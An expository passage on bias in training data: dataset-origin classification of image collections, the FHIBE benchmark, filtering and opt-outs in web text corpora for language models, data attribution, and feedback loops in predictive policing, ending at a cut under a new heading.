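Liu and He thought such traces were not the main cause, because accuracy stayed fairly high when they blurred the images or added noise. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found a trace that survives this treatment. The collections contain images of different original sizes, and resizing an image to the network's standard size leaves a faint pattern that depends on the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave trained networks 1,000 artificial textures that depicted nothing,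 each 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. In another experiment, networks received only the distortion caused by resizing and identified the source 88% to 89% of the time, slightly more often than with the images themselves.

To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou sorted the images into three clusters using DINOv2, a model that represents what an image shows and is relatively insensitive to its resolution. The clustering algorithm had no information about where any image came from. The clusters matched the datasets for 47% of images, and the researchers concluded that earlier work had greatly overstated the differences in content.

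But clustering can miss differences between datasets. An algorithm that looks for the three most natural groups might separate people, landscapes and products, even if every dataset contains all three in different proportions. In Saleknia and Sabokrou's own control, which compared images with artificially sharpened copies, clustering scored 50%, the same as chance, while a simple classifier using the same DINOv2 representation scored 77%. They count this in favour of clustering, because the images differed only in resolution. It also means that clustering can score low even when the representation does contain a difference.

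In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) took the more direct approach of removing most of the visual information from the images before training the classifier.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 82.0% |
| A paragraph describing the image, written by another model | 66.1% |
| A one-sentence description | 63.8% |
| Outlines of objects, without their names | 73.2% |
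| The average colour of the image | 48.5% |
| Nothing (chance) | 33.3% |

A one-sentence description contains no resizing pattern, so a score of 63.8% is good evidence that the collections show different things. Poor resolution could still affect the descriptions indirectly if it made the other model vaguer. The two studies also found broadly similar differences. YFCC has more outdoor scenes and DataComp more product pictures and graphics, while Saleknia and Sabokrou found that CC leans towards people, clothing and interiors. The 84.7% score therefore reflects both content and processing and does not measure either one alone.

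### Where the photographs come from

Where a dataset's photographs come from affects who can use a model. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, compare the geographic origins of several datasets used to test models on images of people. The table shows three collections of web photographs and FHIBE, a benchmark that the same team at Sony AI collected to a plan. The figures for the web collections are estimates from an earlier study.

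| Share of images | COCO | MIAP | FACET | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 44.7% |
| Asia and Oceania | 11.4% | 14.3% | 36.2% | 40.6% |
| Europe | 34.2% | 36.2% | 49.8% | 4.4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| North America | 48.3% | 42.8% | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| High-income countries | 89.1% | 87.5% | 54.0% | 11.5% |
| Low-income countries | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

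With so few African images in a test set, a large failure on them barely changes the overall score. If a model correctly classified 80% of images from elsewhere and 60% of those from Africa, and 3% of the test images were African, its overall accuracy would be 79.4%. A developer would see the problem only by reporting accuracy separately for each region.

In 2019, researchers at Facebook tested six recognition services on photographs from Dollar Street, a collection that shows household objects in homes at many income levels worldwide. The services were roughly 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate on objects from the United States than on those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. They were also less accurate for poorer households, where some objects, such as soap, looked different and others, such as toothbrushes, appeared in unfamiliar places, such as outside a bathroom. These services are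 several generations old, so the figures may not hold for current models.

### The case for collecting more

Many developers hope to solve these problems with scale, by gathering as much data as possible and worrying less about balance. They reason that under covariate shift, it does not matter if some kinds of image are rarer in training than in use, as long as the model has enough examples of every kind and is flexible enough to learn each separately. A large enough collection supplies those examples even when its proportions are badly skewed. A kind of scene that makes up one image in 10,000 contributes 100 images to a collection of a million, but 100,000 to a collection of a billion.

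Liu and He provide some support. They trained a model without labels on each of six datasets and measured each model's loss on all six. The best single dataset gave an average loss of 1.912. An equal mixture of the six gave 1.871 with the same total number of images, so variety helped even without extra size. But on each dataset, the model trained only on that dataset did better than the model trained on the mixture, which included only a sixth of that dataset's images.

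Their results also suggest why size alone may add little variety. DataComp has a billion images and LAION, another of the six datasets, has two billion, but both come from Common Crawl. When Liu and He tested every combination of three datasets, accuracy was between 63% and 72% in the four combinations that included both DataComp and LAION, and at least 82% in the other sixteen. The network had trouble telling the two apart, as we would expect if crawling the same pages again mostly collects similar images.

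A larger crawl also leaves the proportions roughly unchanged. If 3% of the images come from Africa, doubling the crawl doubles their number but not their share, and a model too small to learn everything will still fit the other 97% first. Households that put no photographs online are missing from a crawl of any size, so the overlap condition fails and the model has to extrapolate from homes that look different.

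Scale probably helps with things that are rare on the web, but not with things that are missing from it. A developer can tell which case applies only by testing on enough images of the people and places in question, and a test set taken from the same web pages will not contain enough of them.

### Photographs collected to a plan

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is a test set designed to evaluate fairness and robustness across different people, cameras and surroundings (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Sony hired three companies to recruit participants, who submitted photographs of themselves, including old ones.

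In a strict quota sample, recruiters continue until every group reaches a set size. FHIBE used a looser version, in which Sony asked for minimum shares of various poses and required at least 70% of each company's images to show the whole body. The companies also generally offered higher pay to groups that were hard to recruit.

Everyone pictured signed a consent form designed to meet European data protection law. Participants were typically paid 12 times the local minimum wage. They can withdraw their images at any time and keep the money, and Sony then tries to find similar replacements. Software painted over bystanders and details such as number plates, and a person then checked each image.

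Participants also reported their own age, ancestry and pronouns, along with details such as their hair type and what they were doing in the picture. In most web datasets, annotators have to guess these things. A wrong guess can cause offence, and it can also distort the test. If the annotator and the model both get someone's gender wrong because of a haircut, the test will count the model's mistake as a correct answer.

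Sony bought 28,703 images for FHIBE at a total of about $308,500, or $10.75 each, and rejected nearly two-thirds of them, often because of poor quality or faulty consent forms. Checking, legal advice and the data platform cost another $450,000. That comes to about $74 for each published image, not counting the work of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers involved at various times over two to three years. Pictures without people are cheaper. GeoDE's 61,940 images cost $1.08 each, excluding researchers' time. At FHIBE's purchase price, a training set as large as DataComp would cost more than $10 billion, so planned collection of this kind is practical for testing but not for training large models.

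### What the benchmark revealed

Xiang and colleagues tested models on eight tasks, such as finding faces and outlining bodies. The groups that models handled best more often included people under 30, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry. The groups they handled worst more often included people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. But the pattern varied from model to model. One face detector, MTCNN, did best on a group of women of African ancestry with fairly light skin. (The study records pronouns rather than gender, so "women" here means people who use "she".)

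The detailed annotations also helped explain some of the gaps. Face detectors found women's faces more reliably than men's, and for one detector, RetinaFace, an important reason was that more of the men were bald. Models that check whether two photographs show the same person were less accurate for women, whose hairstyles varied more between pictures. The better remedy might be to train them to cope with changes of hairstyle, but a developer who knew only that the models did worse on women might collect more photographs of women instead.

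Models that detect people did better on darker skin in FHIBE but better on lighter skin in another benchmark, FACET. For one widely used detector, Xiang and colleagues found that accuracy depended on how much of the body was visible. Among images that showed most of the body, they found no significant difference by skin tone. The direction of a measured bias can therefore depend on how a test set's subjects are posed, which researchers can't check if the benchmark records only skin tone.

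They also tested two general models trained largely on images and text from the web. CLIP, released in 2021, was more likely to label a scene as rural if the person in it was of African or Asian ancestry. When asked what crime the person had committed, which a photograph cannot show, BLIP-2, released in 2023, gave abusive answers more often about people from these groups. This is further evidence that scale alone had not removed such associations, at least from models of that generation.

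### What planned collection leaves out

FHIBE also filtered who could take part. Participants had to be adults, pass a short English test and have a digital camera released in 2011 or later with at least eight megapixels. They also had to be registered with one of the recruiting companies or find out about the project in some other way. Although 45% of the images come from Africa and 71.5% from countries the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income, only 0.3% come from low-income countries, a slightly smaller share than in COCO.

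FHIBE's pictures are also less varied than those on the web. On a standard measure of visual diversity, they score 70, compared with 86 for COCO and 151 for MIAP. The subjects tend to stand near the camera, in the middle of the frame, which probably explains why models did better on FHIBE than on web photographs in many tasks. A good score on FHIBE is therefore weak evidence that a model will work well on photographs of crowded streets.

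Paying participants also affected which images ended up in the dataset. Some participants appear to have submitted other people's photographs, perhaps to claim the higher rates for groups that were hard to recruit. Sony removed 3,848 suspicious images, which more often showed people who were older, had lighter skin or had ancestry from Europe, the Americas or Oceania. Removing them made it more likely that the people pictured had consented, but it also changed the demographic mix. When staff searched online for 400 of the remaining participants, they found images of 14, which suggests that about 3.5% of the participants left at that stage were also doubtful.

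Small groups limit what the benchmark can show. Dividing it by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups with a median of nine images. If a model makes no mistakes on nine independent images, its true error rate could still be as high as 28% at the 95% confidence level. Xiang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing only groups with at least ten people when looking for the best and worst results.

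Even a much larger FHIBE could not measure how often a model fails among, for example, all Nigerian women over 50, because it would not be a probability sample. Weighting FHIBE by age and country would correct its proportions, but the Nigerian women in it would still be those who spoke English, owned a suitable camera and wanted the work. The benchmark can show that a model fails for some of them, which is often reason enough to fix it. If it finds no failures among them, the model may still fail for other Nigerian women.

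## Web text for language models: crawling, filtering and withdrawal of consent

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in trillions of tokens of text. Nobody could commission that much writing, so developers take most of it from the web. They usually start from Common Crawl, the non-profit archive that also supplied DataComp's images and publishes a new snapshot every month or so. A page then has to pass a series of filters before a model trains on it, and small differences in pass rates compound. A kind of page with an 80% chance of passing each of four filters has a 41% chance of reaching the model, while one with a 60% chance at each filter has a 13% chance.

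### From web page to training set

Common Crawl's software finds pages by following links and gives priority to sites that many other sites link to. The sampling frame excludes pages behind a login and everything people write in messaging apps. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared a recent Common Crawl snapshot with the million most visited websites. The topics and languages were similar, but the snapshot had less adult content and more German.

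Popular websites don't represent everyone who writes. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, an English corpus that Google researchers built from an April 2019 snapshot of the web. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of its pages. For every 1,000 pages hosted there, India hosted 34, and Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines hosted at most one each, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures understate the countries' contributions because many of their sites are hosted abroad.

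Language identification usually removes the most text. In a test on part of a 2025 snapshot, *FLUX* (2026) reports that keeping only English discarded 81% of the tokens. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that when FineWeb, a widely used English corpus of 15 trillion tokens, was built, this step removed about 60% of documents. Part of the difference is probably because *FLUX* counts tokens rather than documents, using the vocabulary of an older model, GPT-2, which breaks most other languages into many small pieces. *FineWeb2* used the documents removed from FineWeb to build a multilingual corpus.

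Language-identification software gives each page a probability of being English, and the developer picks a cutoff. C4 used 0.99 and FineWeb used 0.65, though with different software. A high cutoff keeps out non-English text, but it probably also removes pages that mix two languages or use a dialect that was rare in the software's training data.

Next, C4's developers applied cleaning rules. They deleted every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark and every page with fewer than five sentences, which removed menus and buttons but also a lot of poetry and casual writing. They then dropped any page containing a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions.

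| C4 | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Identified as English | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| After the cleaning rules | 395 million | 198 billion |
| After the word list | 365 million | 156 billion |

The word list removed 8% of the remaining documents but 21% of the remaining tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 430 for those that stayed. A single listed word excludes a page, and a long page is more likely to contain one. When Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of the excluded documents by subject, only 31% fell into groups that were mostly sexual. Others concerned medicine, law or politics, including same-sex marriage.

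They also estimated each document's dialect with a model based on tweets and census data. The word list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4. Working backwards from the removal rates, it would have made up only about 0.11% without the word list. So the list was clearly unfair to these writers, but most of the shortage arose earlier, from what people publish on web pages, what the crawler finds and what the language filter accepts. (A dialect model based on tweets may also miss some of this writing on ordinary web pages.)

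Deduplication removes near-copies. FineWeb's developers reduced each page to a short fingerprint of its word sequences and dropped pages whose fingerprints largely matched. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), they did this separately for each snapshot. A page that stays online for years can therefore count dozens of times across FineWeb's 96 snapshots, while a page that its owner deletes after a month counts once.

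Finally, developers decide how much each source should count. GPT-3's training mix was 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia, with rounding. At those proportions, training used less than half of the filtered crawl but went through Wikipedia about three times. Unlike survey weights, these proportions are not set to match a target population. A mix that matched what people ask chatbots would look very different. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) found that news sites supplied nearly 40% of the tokens from C4's largest websites, while fewer than 1% of a sample of ChatGPT conversations concerned news. More than 30% of the conversations asked for creative writing, which was scarce in the corpus.

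### Whose writing a quality classifier prefers

Rules about punctuation and length can't tell a good article from a dull one. For GPT-3, OpenAI therefore trained a classifier to recognise text resembling sources it regarded as good. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description. Their positive examples came from Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit, and their negative examples were random pages from Common Crawl. The classifier is a logistic regression:

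score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ w_j x_j))

Here x_j measures how often a word or short phrase j occurs in the text, and training sets the weights w_j and the constant b. The score estimates the probability that the text came from the favoured sources. The classifier predicts a text's source, just as the networks discussed earlier predict which dataset a photograph came from, and nothing in its training indicates whether a text is true or well argued.

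OpenAI kept each page with probability (2 − score)^−9, which is 100% for a score of 1, 42% for 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5 and 0.2% for 0. Unusually, the developer knows every selection probability and none is zero, so inverse probability weighting could undo the filter, although each kept page that scored 0 would then count 512 times.

Gururangan and colleagues applied their classifier to 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles scored higher on average if they came from larger schools, from cities, or from areas with more graduates and more expensive homes. Each effect was modest. Other things being equal, articles scored one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, and 6.9 points lower in a fully rural county than in a fully urban one. But the inclusion formula makes such gaps proportionally larger. An urban article that scores 50%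 has a 2.6% chance of inclusion, while a rural one that scores 43% has a 1.7% chance.

Together, the school and neighbourhood characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between newspapers. Subject mattered much more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those using "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower than those that didn't. All the schools used the same website template, so they were not a random sample.

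The researchers then compared the score with other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets had similar score distributions. Among essays from an English exam, the score correlated at only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the essay question predicted the score far better. Essays about advertising scored very high, while essays about travelling in a group, which invited personal stories, scored very low. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and drama scored lower than fan fiction.

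### What benchmarks measure

Filtering nevertheless makes models better at standard tests. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) tested each processing step by training models on the resulting data, and every step raised the average score. The paper also introduces a smaller corpus, FineWeb-Edu. To build it, a language model rated about half a million passages for educational value from 0 to 5, and a classifier that needs less computation learned to imitate the ratings. Keeping only passages rated 3 or more left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens and raised the average score by about another 2%.

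This is good evidence that the filters help with what the tests cover. But many of the tests consist of exam questions, and a filter that selects text resembling lessons should help with those. A benchmark score is another proxy label, like medical cost in the hospital software. A filter could raise the score while making the model worse at understanding African American English or writing a poem, and the score would not reflect the decline unless the tests included those tasks.

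Some test material is also in the training data. Dodge and colleagues found that C4 contains, word for word, 53.6% of the sentences in one reading test built from Wikipedia. A classifier that favours Wikipedia will tend to keep such sentences, which could raise scores without making the model more capable. Aggressive filtering can also lower benchmark performance, as it did with a GPT-3-style classifier in a 2021 study cited by Gururangan and colleagues.

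### Licences and opt-outs

Website owners, as well as developers, increasingly select what goes into training data. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the sources of AI training data, has documented how poorly the owners' wishes are recorded. Its first audit, in 2023, covered more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly ones used to adapt models to particular tasks. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence in over 70% of cases and had error rates above 50%. A developer who tries to exclude datasets with a non-commercial licence must therefore rely on a field that is often blank or wrong.

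The Initiative's second audit, by Longpre and colleagues, examined about 14,000 websites behind three large corpora, including C4. Site owners can list which crawlers may visit in a file called robots.txt. In mid-2023, about 1% of the corpora's tokens came from sites that completely barred at least one of the main AI or archiving crawlers. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and among large news sites from 3% to nearly 45%. Terms of service, which crawlers mostly ignore, restricted the use of about 45% of C4.

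Robots.txt is also a crude way to record consent. An owner has to name each crawler separately, and 4.5% of sites barred names that Anthropic doesn't recognise but left out its actual crawler. Some companies' crawlers go unblocked because few people have heard of them. Compliance is voluntary. In tests that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite, the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt, but *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites evidence that crawlers in general obey strict rules less often than lenient ones.

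By September 2025, 10.6% of the million most visited websites completely barred GPTBot, the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that this share differed greatly between kinds of site.

| Kind of website | Share that bars GPTBot |
|---|---|
| The 1,000 most visited | 25.2% |
| Shopping | 4.0% |
| News outlets with high factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| News outlets with mixed accuracy | 8.4% |
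| News outlets with low accuracy | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral outlets | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning outlets | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 4.1% |

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found the same pattern. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. Both studies took their accuracy ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so any errors in those ratings would affect both.

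The latest counts come from companies that sell web-scraping tools. In July 2026, HasData's *The AI Crawler Block Index* (2026) found that 15% of 10,894 sites barred at least one AI crawler, and that news publishers did so five times as often as other sites. Publishers made up about a tenth of the sample, so roughly 53% of them barred a crawler, compared with 11% of other sites. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) reports that 66 of 100 newspaper sites name an AI crawler in their robots.txt file. The samples differ, but these figures suggest that opting out has spread more slowly since 2025.

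Checking robots.txt may miss a newer kind of barrier, because a network can block crawlers without the block being listed in that file. Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of internet traffic, moved in July 2025 to block AI crawlers by default, as *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes. A default block also changes who selects the data, since a site can now drop out without its owner deciding to.

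### How withdrawal changes the mix

Sites block AI crawlers for reasons related to what they publish. In mid-2025 Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, while OpenAI's fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. A newspaper funded by advertising and subscriptions loses readers if a chatbot answers their questions instead. A shop still wants customers to hear about its products, and people who run a site to spread a political message probably welcome any audience.

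For example, a set of 100 articles might contain 80 from reputable news sites and 20 from misinformation sites. If 60% of the reputable articles and 9% of the misinformation disappear, 32 and 18 articles remain. Misinformation then makes up 36% of the set instead of 20%, even though no more of it has been published.

Real corpora have changed less than this. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that the share of FineWeb's tokens from hyperpartisan sites, those whose links circulated mainly among Democrats or mainly among Republicans, rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. They don't claim that opt-outs caused the rise, but its size is close to what opt-outs would produce. Around 7% of hyperpartisan sites and 18.5% of balanced ones barred GPTBot, and the pattern for Common Crawl's own crawler was similar. A corpus that started out 27.7% hyperpartisan and lost text at those rates would end up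 30.4% hyperpartisan. Over the same period, the share of tokens from highly accurate news outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%.

According to FineWeb-Edu's classifier, 9.7% of FineWeb's text since 2022 qualifies as educational, up from 8.3% before. But over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that now bar Common Crawl. The corpus still includes these sites' old pages but lacks their new ones, so what a model learns from them will gradually go out of date.

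Developers can also apply opt-outs to text crawled before a site objected. *Apertus* (2025), an open Swiss language model, applied current opt-outs to every crawl since 2013, which removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. The amount of data lost depends heavily on how a developer treats sites that have expressed no preference. For one collection of web images, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) calculates that excluding known objectors would remove about 2%, while keeping only sites with known permissions would remove about 96%.

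Opt-outs also affect some AI companies more than others. *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, whose owners have licensing agreements with OpenAI, admit its crawlers and bar others. A site may also bar a company's training crawler but admit the one that fetches pages to answer users' questions, so a chatbot can quote a newspaper that its underlying model never trained on.

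### Experiments that change the training data

An audit can show what a corpus contains, but to learn how missing text would have affected a model, researchers have to train models with and without it. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained one model on FineWeb-Edu and another on the same corpus without sites that had opted out by January 2025, which removed 8% of the tokens. For a third model, they also excluded 1,158 news publishers, which removed a further 4%. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and trained on 100 billion tokens, so the models differed in the mix of text they saw but not the amount.

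The average scores on ten general tests were 42.5% with the full corpus, 42.8% without the objectors and 42.6% without the news publishers. Opting out seems to have made no difference, but a difference would hardly be detectable in such small models. On one five-choice test, where guessing gives 20%, the model trained on the full corpus scored 20.8% and the one trained without the objectors scored 20.2%. The latter's slight lead in the overall average came from a single test, and without that test the order reverses.

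In other tests, however, the model trained without the objectors was worse at facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting statements altered to mislead it. Fan and colleagues also continued training a model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the objectors, adding back one kind of excluded site at a time.

| Accuracy | Reuters news | Biomedical research | Health and science claims |
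|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added back | 65.1% | 61.4% | 44.5% |
| News sites added back | 64.6% | 61.2% | 44.7% |
| Medical sites added back | 65.1% | 63.0% | 46.9% |
| Maths and science sites added back | 65.3% | 61.6% | 45.6% |

Only the medical sites made a consistent difference in their own field, and it was small. News seems to matter less because other sites copy it. After the *New York Times* site was removed, 0.27% of the documents in the corpus still shared a passage of 50 words or more with its articles, compared with 0.35% before. Specialised medical writing probably has fewer copies elsewhere.

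As of January 2025, these results are reassuring about general knowledge in small models. They don't address the worry about partisan sources, because none of the tests measured political slant. In a 2023 experiment that did measure it, Shangbin Feng and colleagues further trained existing language models on either left-leaning or right-leaning text, and the models' answers to a political questionnaire generally shifted toward the slant of that text. But the corpora were partisan throughout, so the experiment can't show what a rise from 28% to 31% would do.

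### Tracing an output to its sources

Fan and colleagues removed thousands of sites at once. A newspaper or an artist may want to know how much their own work contributed to a particular output. The usual definition of influence is a comparison. If f(D) is some feature of the model's behaviour after training on data D, such as the probability of writing a certain sentence, then the influence of an item z is

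f(D) − f(D without z)

Calculating this directly means training a new model for every item. Influence functions, a method from statistics, approximate the answer from one trained model:

f(D without z) − f(D) ≈ (1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training items and ∇L(z) measures how the loss on z responds to small changes in the parameters. H measures how sharply the average loss curves, which determines how far the parameters would move without z, and ∇f converts that movement into a change in behaviour. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which large models rarely do. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, 2025) shows that an item's influence changes during training and can switch from helpful to harmful, so a single figure from the finished model may be misleading.

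Another approach is to search for matching text. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, highlights long passages in an answer that occur word for word in the model's training data. It works for the institute's OLMo models because their training data are public. This is rare among commercial models, and disclosure laws only partly change that. A match shows where the words occur, but not that the model would have answered differently without that page. If fifty sites carry the same news agency story, the tool can list them all, yet removing any one of them from the training data would probably not change the answer.

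Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, found a way to measure exactly how removing a training picture changes a diffusion model's output, without retraining the model. Diffusion models generate an image by gradually removing noise. Theirs averages the predictions of several components, each trained on a different part of the data. Suppose there are six pictures and four components, and each picture is used to train a different pair of components. To remove a picture, the researchers drop its two components. Every other picture was assigned to a different pair, so at least one of the remaining components was trained on it. With 20 components and pictures assigned to groups of ten, the method could handle 184,756 pictures.

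For each generated image, they removed every item in turn and reran the model with the same starting noise. The largest change that any removal caused is the image's counterfactual radius:

radius = max over i of distance(image, image without item i)

A small radius means that no single item made much difference. Dai and Gifford trained 24 such models on training sets of 256 to 162,770 images, and the average radius shrank as the sets grew. The same happened when an "item" was every picture of one person or every work by one artist. Removing the works of the painter who most closely matched the output changed it substantially in one example with 1,336 artworks, but barely changed it in another with 50,000.

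They checked the method against the direct one by training 1,282 ordinary models on small sets of handwritten digits, and found the same decline. The largest training set was thousands of times smaller than those used for some commercial image generators, so applying the result to such systems is an extrapolation, although the trend makes it a reasonable one. There are exceptions, since researchers have found commercial models producing near-copies of training images at a rate of about one in a million.

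### When a whole group is missing

This implies that an individual artist or website that opts out will usually have little effect on what a large model produces. It also weakens any scheme to pay creators according to their influence on each output, because most of those influences would be close to zero. Dai and Gifford suspect that this happens because the features a model learns are spread redundantly across many training items. If so, the same should hold for language models. The results for news fit that explanation, but Dai and Gifford's experiments covered only images.

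A group of works can influence a model more than the sum of its members' individual influences. Suppose 40 painters in a training set work in a certain style, and a model can imitate the style if it has seen at least ten of them. Removing any one painter leaves 39, so each painter's individual influence is zero, but removing all 40 eliminates the style. Dai and Gifford say that their findings don't rule out attributing an output to a larger subset of the data.

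In one of their tests, the effect of removing a group also shrank as the training set grew. They divided a set of digits into 96 equal groups and removed one group at a time, so that the share removed stayed the same. But they had formed the groups at random, so each group resembled the other 95, and the remaining data could stand in for it. Documents in African American English, or specialised medical journals, are not random samples of the web, and removing a group should matter more the less the rest of the corpus resembles it.

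Withdrawing any one website can therefore make no difference to a model, even though withdrawing all similar sites does. To measure the combined effect, researchers would have to remove the whole group from the training data and test the model on tasks where that group's writing is useful, as Fan and colleagues did with medicine. To measure the effect of writing that no crawler ever collected, they would have to obtain some and add it.

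## Predictive policing and machine-written text: models that produce their own training data

A police department can use a model to decide where to send patrols, then add what the patrols find to the records used to train the next version. A language model's output can end up on web pages that developers use to train its successors. In both cases the model influences its own future training data. Researchers call this a feedback loop, and it can make an error in one round grow in the next.

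### Drug crime in Oakland

PredPol, an American company, sold software that forecast where crime would occur. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran the company's published algorithm on records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because they could use a health survey to estimate drug use without relying on police data.

That estimate combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population, a simulated list of residents that matches the city's demographics. The result was a likely number of drug users for each square on a map. Estimated drug use mostly followed population density, but recorded drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and along International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

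PredPol's algorithm comes from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks. It forecasts the crime rate in area r on day t as

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θ ω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

Here μ_r is the area's background rate and t_i is the time of each earlier crime there. The constant θ sets how much each crime raises the forecast, and ω sets how fast that effect fades. The formula uses no information about race or individuals, but it includes only recorded crimes.

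Lum and Isaac produced a forecast for every day of 2011 and noted which squares the algorithm would have marked for extra patrols. Black residents would have been targeted at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups. This disparity came from the existing records, without any feedback. They then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The crime forecasts for targeted squares rose steadily relative to those for other squares. Because the 20% was assumed, the simulation shows how a feedback loop would develop if extra patrols found extra crime, but not how much extra crime they actually find.

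The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions, and that the company did not forecast drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the research non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Lum and Isaac reply that their argument applies to any model trained on uncorrected police records. Critics also objected that people don't always use drugs at home, as the estimate assumes. Lum and Isaac respond that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession. Street dealing could explain part of a 200-fold gap, but the survey-based estimate would have to be badly wrong to explain all of it.

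### An urn with two colours

A loop can mislead even when every patrol records crime accurately. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed this with an urn that holds a red ball for each crime recorded in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Each day has three steps:

1. The department draws a ball at random and sends its only officer to the matching district. A district with 60% of the past records therefore has a 60% chance of a visit.
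2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate.
3. The department puts the ball back and, if the officer found a crime, adds another of the same colour.

No ball is added for the district the officer did not visit. If crime is equally common in A and B, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose probability depends on the starting balls, not on the crime rate. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely.

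Now suppose that a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, so that B has 11/21 = 52.4% of the crime. While the urn is evenly split, 52.4% of new balls are black, which matches B's share of the crime. But once 52.4% of all the balls are black, B gets more visits as well as more discoveries per visit, and 54.8% of new balls are black. The share of black balls keeps rising past the correct value, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually approaches 100%.

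Suppose a police department makes 1,000 patrols a month and divides them among areas in proportion to the crimes it recorded in each the month before.

| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 12 | 260 | 740 | 26 | 81 |
| 24 | 100 | 900 | 10 | 99 |

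B has only a tenth more crime than A, but after two years it gets nine times as many patrols. How fast patrols shift to B depends on how soon the department drops old records. If it kept every record and started with 100 from each district, B would get about 56% of patrols after 24 months, and it would take billions of months to reach 90%. The proof shows that one district eventually gets every patrol, but when districts are this similar, patrols come close to that split within a few years only if the department drops old records quickly.

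Unequal starting records can do more harm. In the Oakland data that Ensign and colleagues used, the district with the most drug incidents had 609 and a randomly chosen one had 7. Estimated drug use was 3.69 incidents a day in the first and 2.36 in the second, so the first should get 61% of the patrols. When the urn is filled from the records, the first district starts with 99% of the patrols, and in the simulations its share rose to 100%.

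Residents' crime reports slow the feedback loop because they come in from both districts wherever the patrols go. If reports match the true crime rates and count as much as crimes the police discover, the paper's formula gives B a final share of 53.6% instead of 52.4%, and the busier Oakland district 66% instead of 61%. Most of the runaway effect therefore disappears if residents report crime equally well everywhere.

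### Discounting what patrols find

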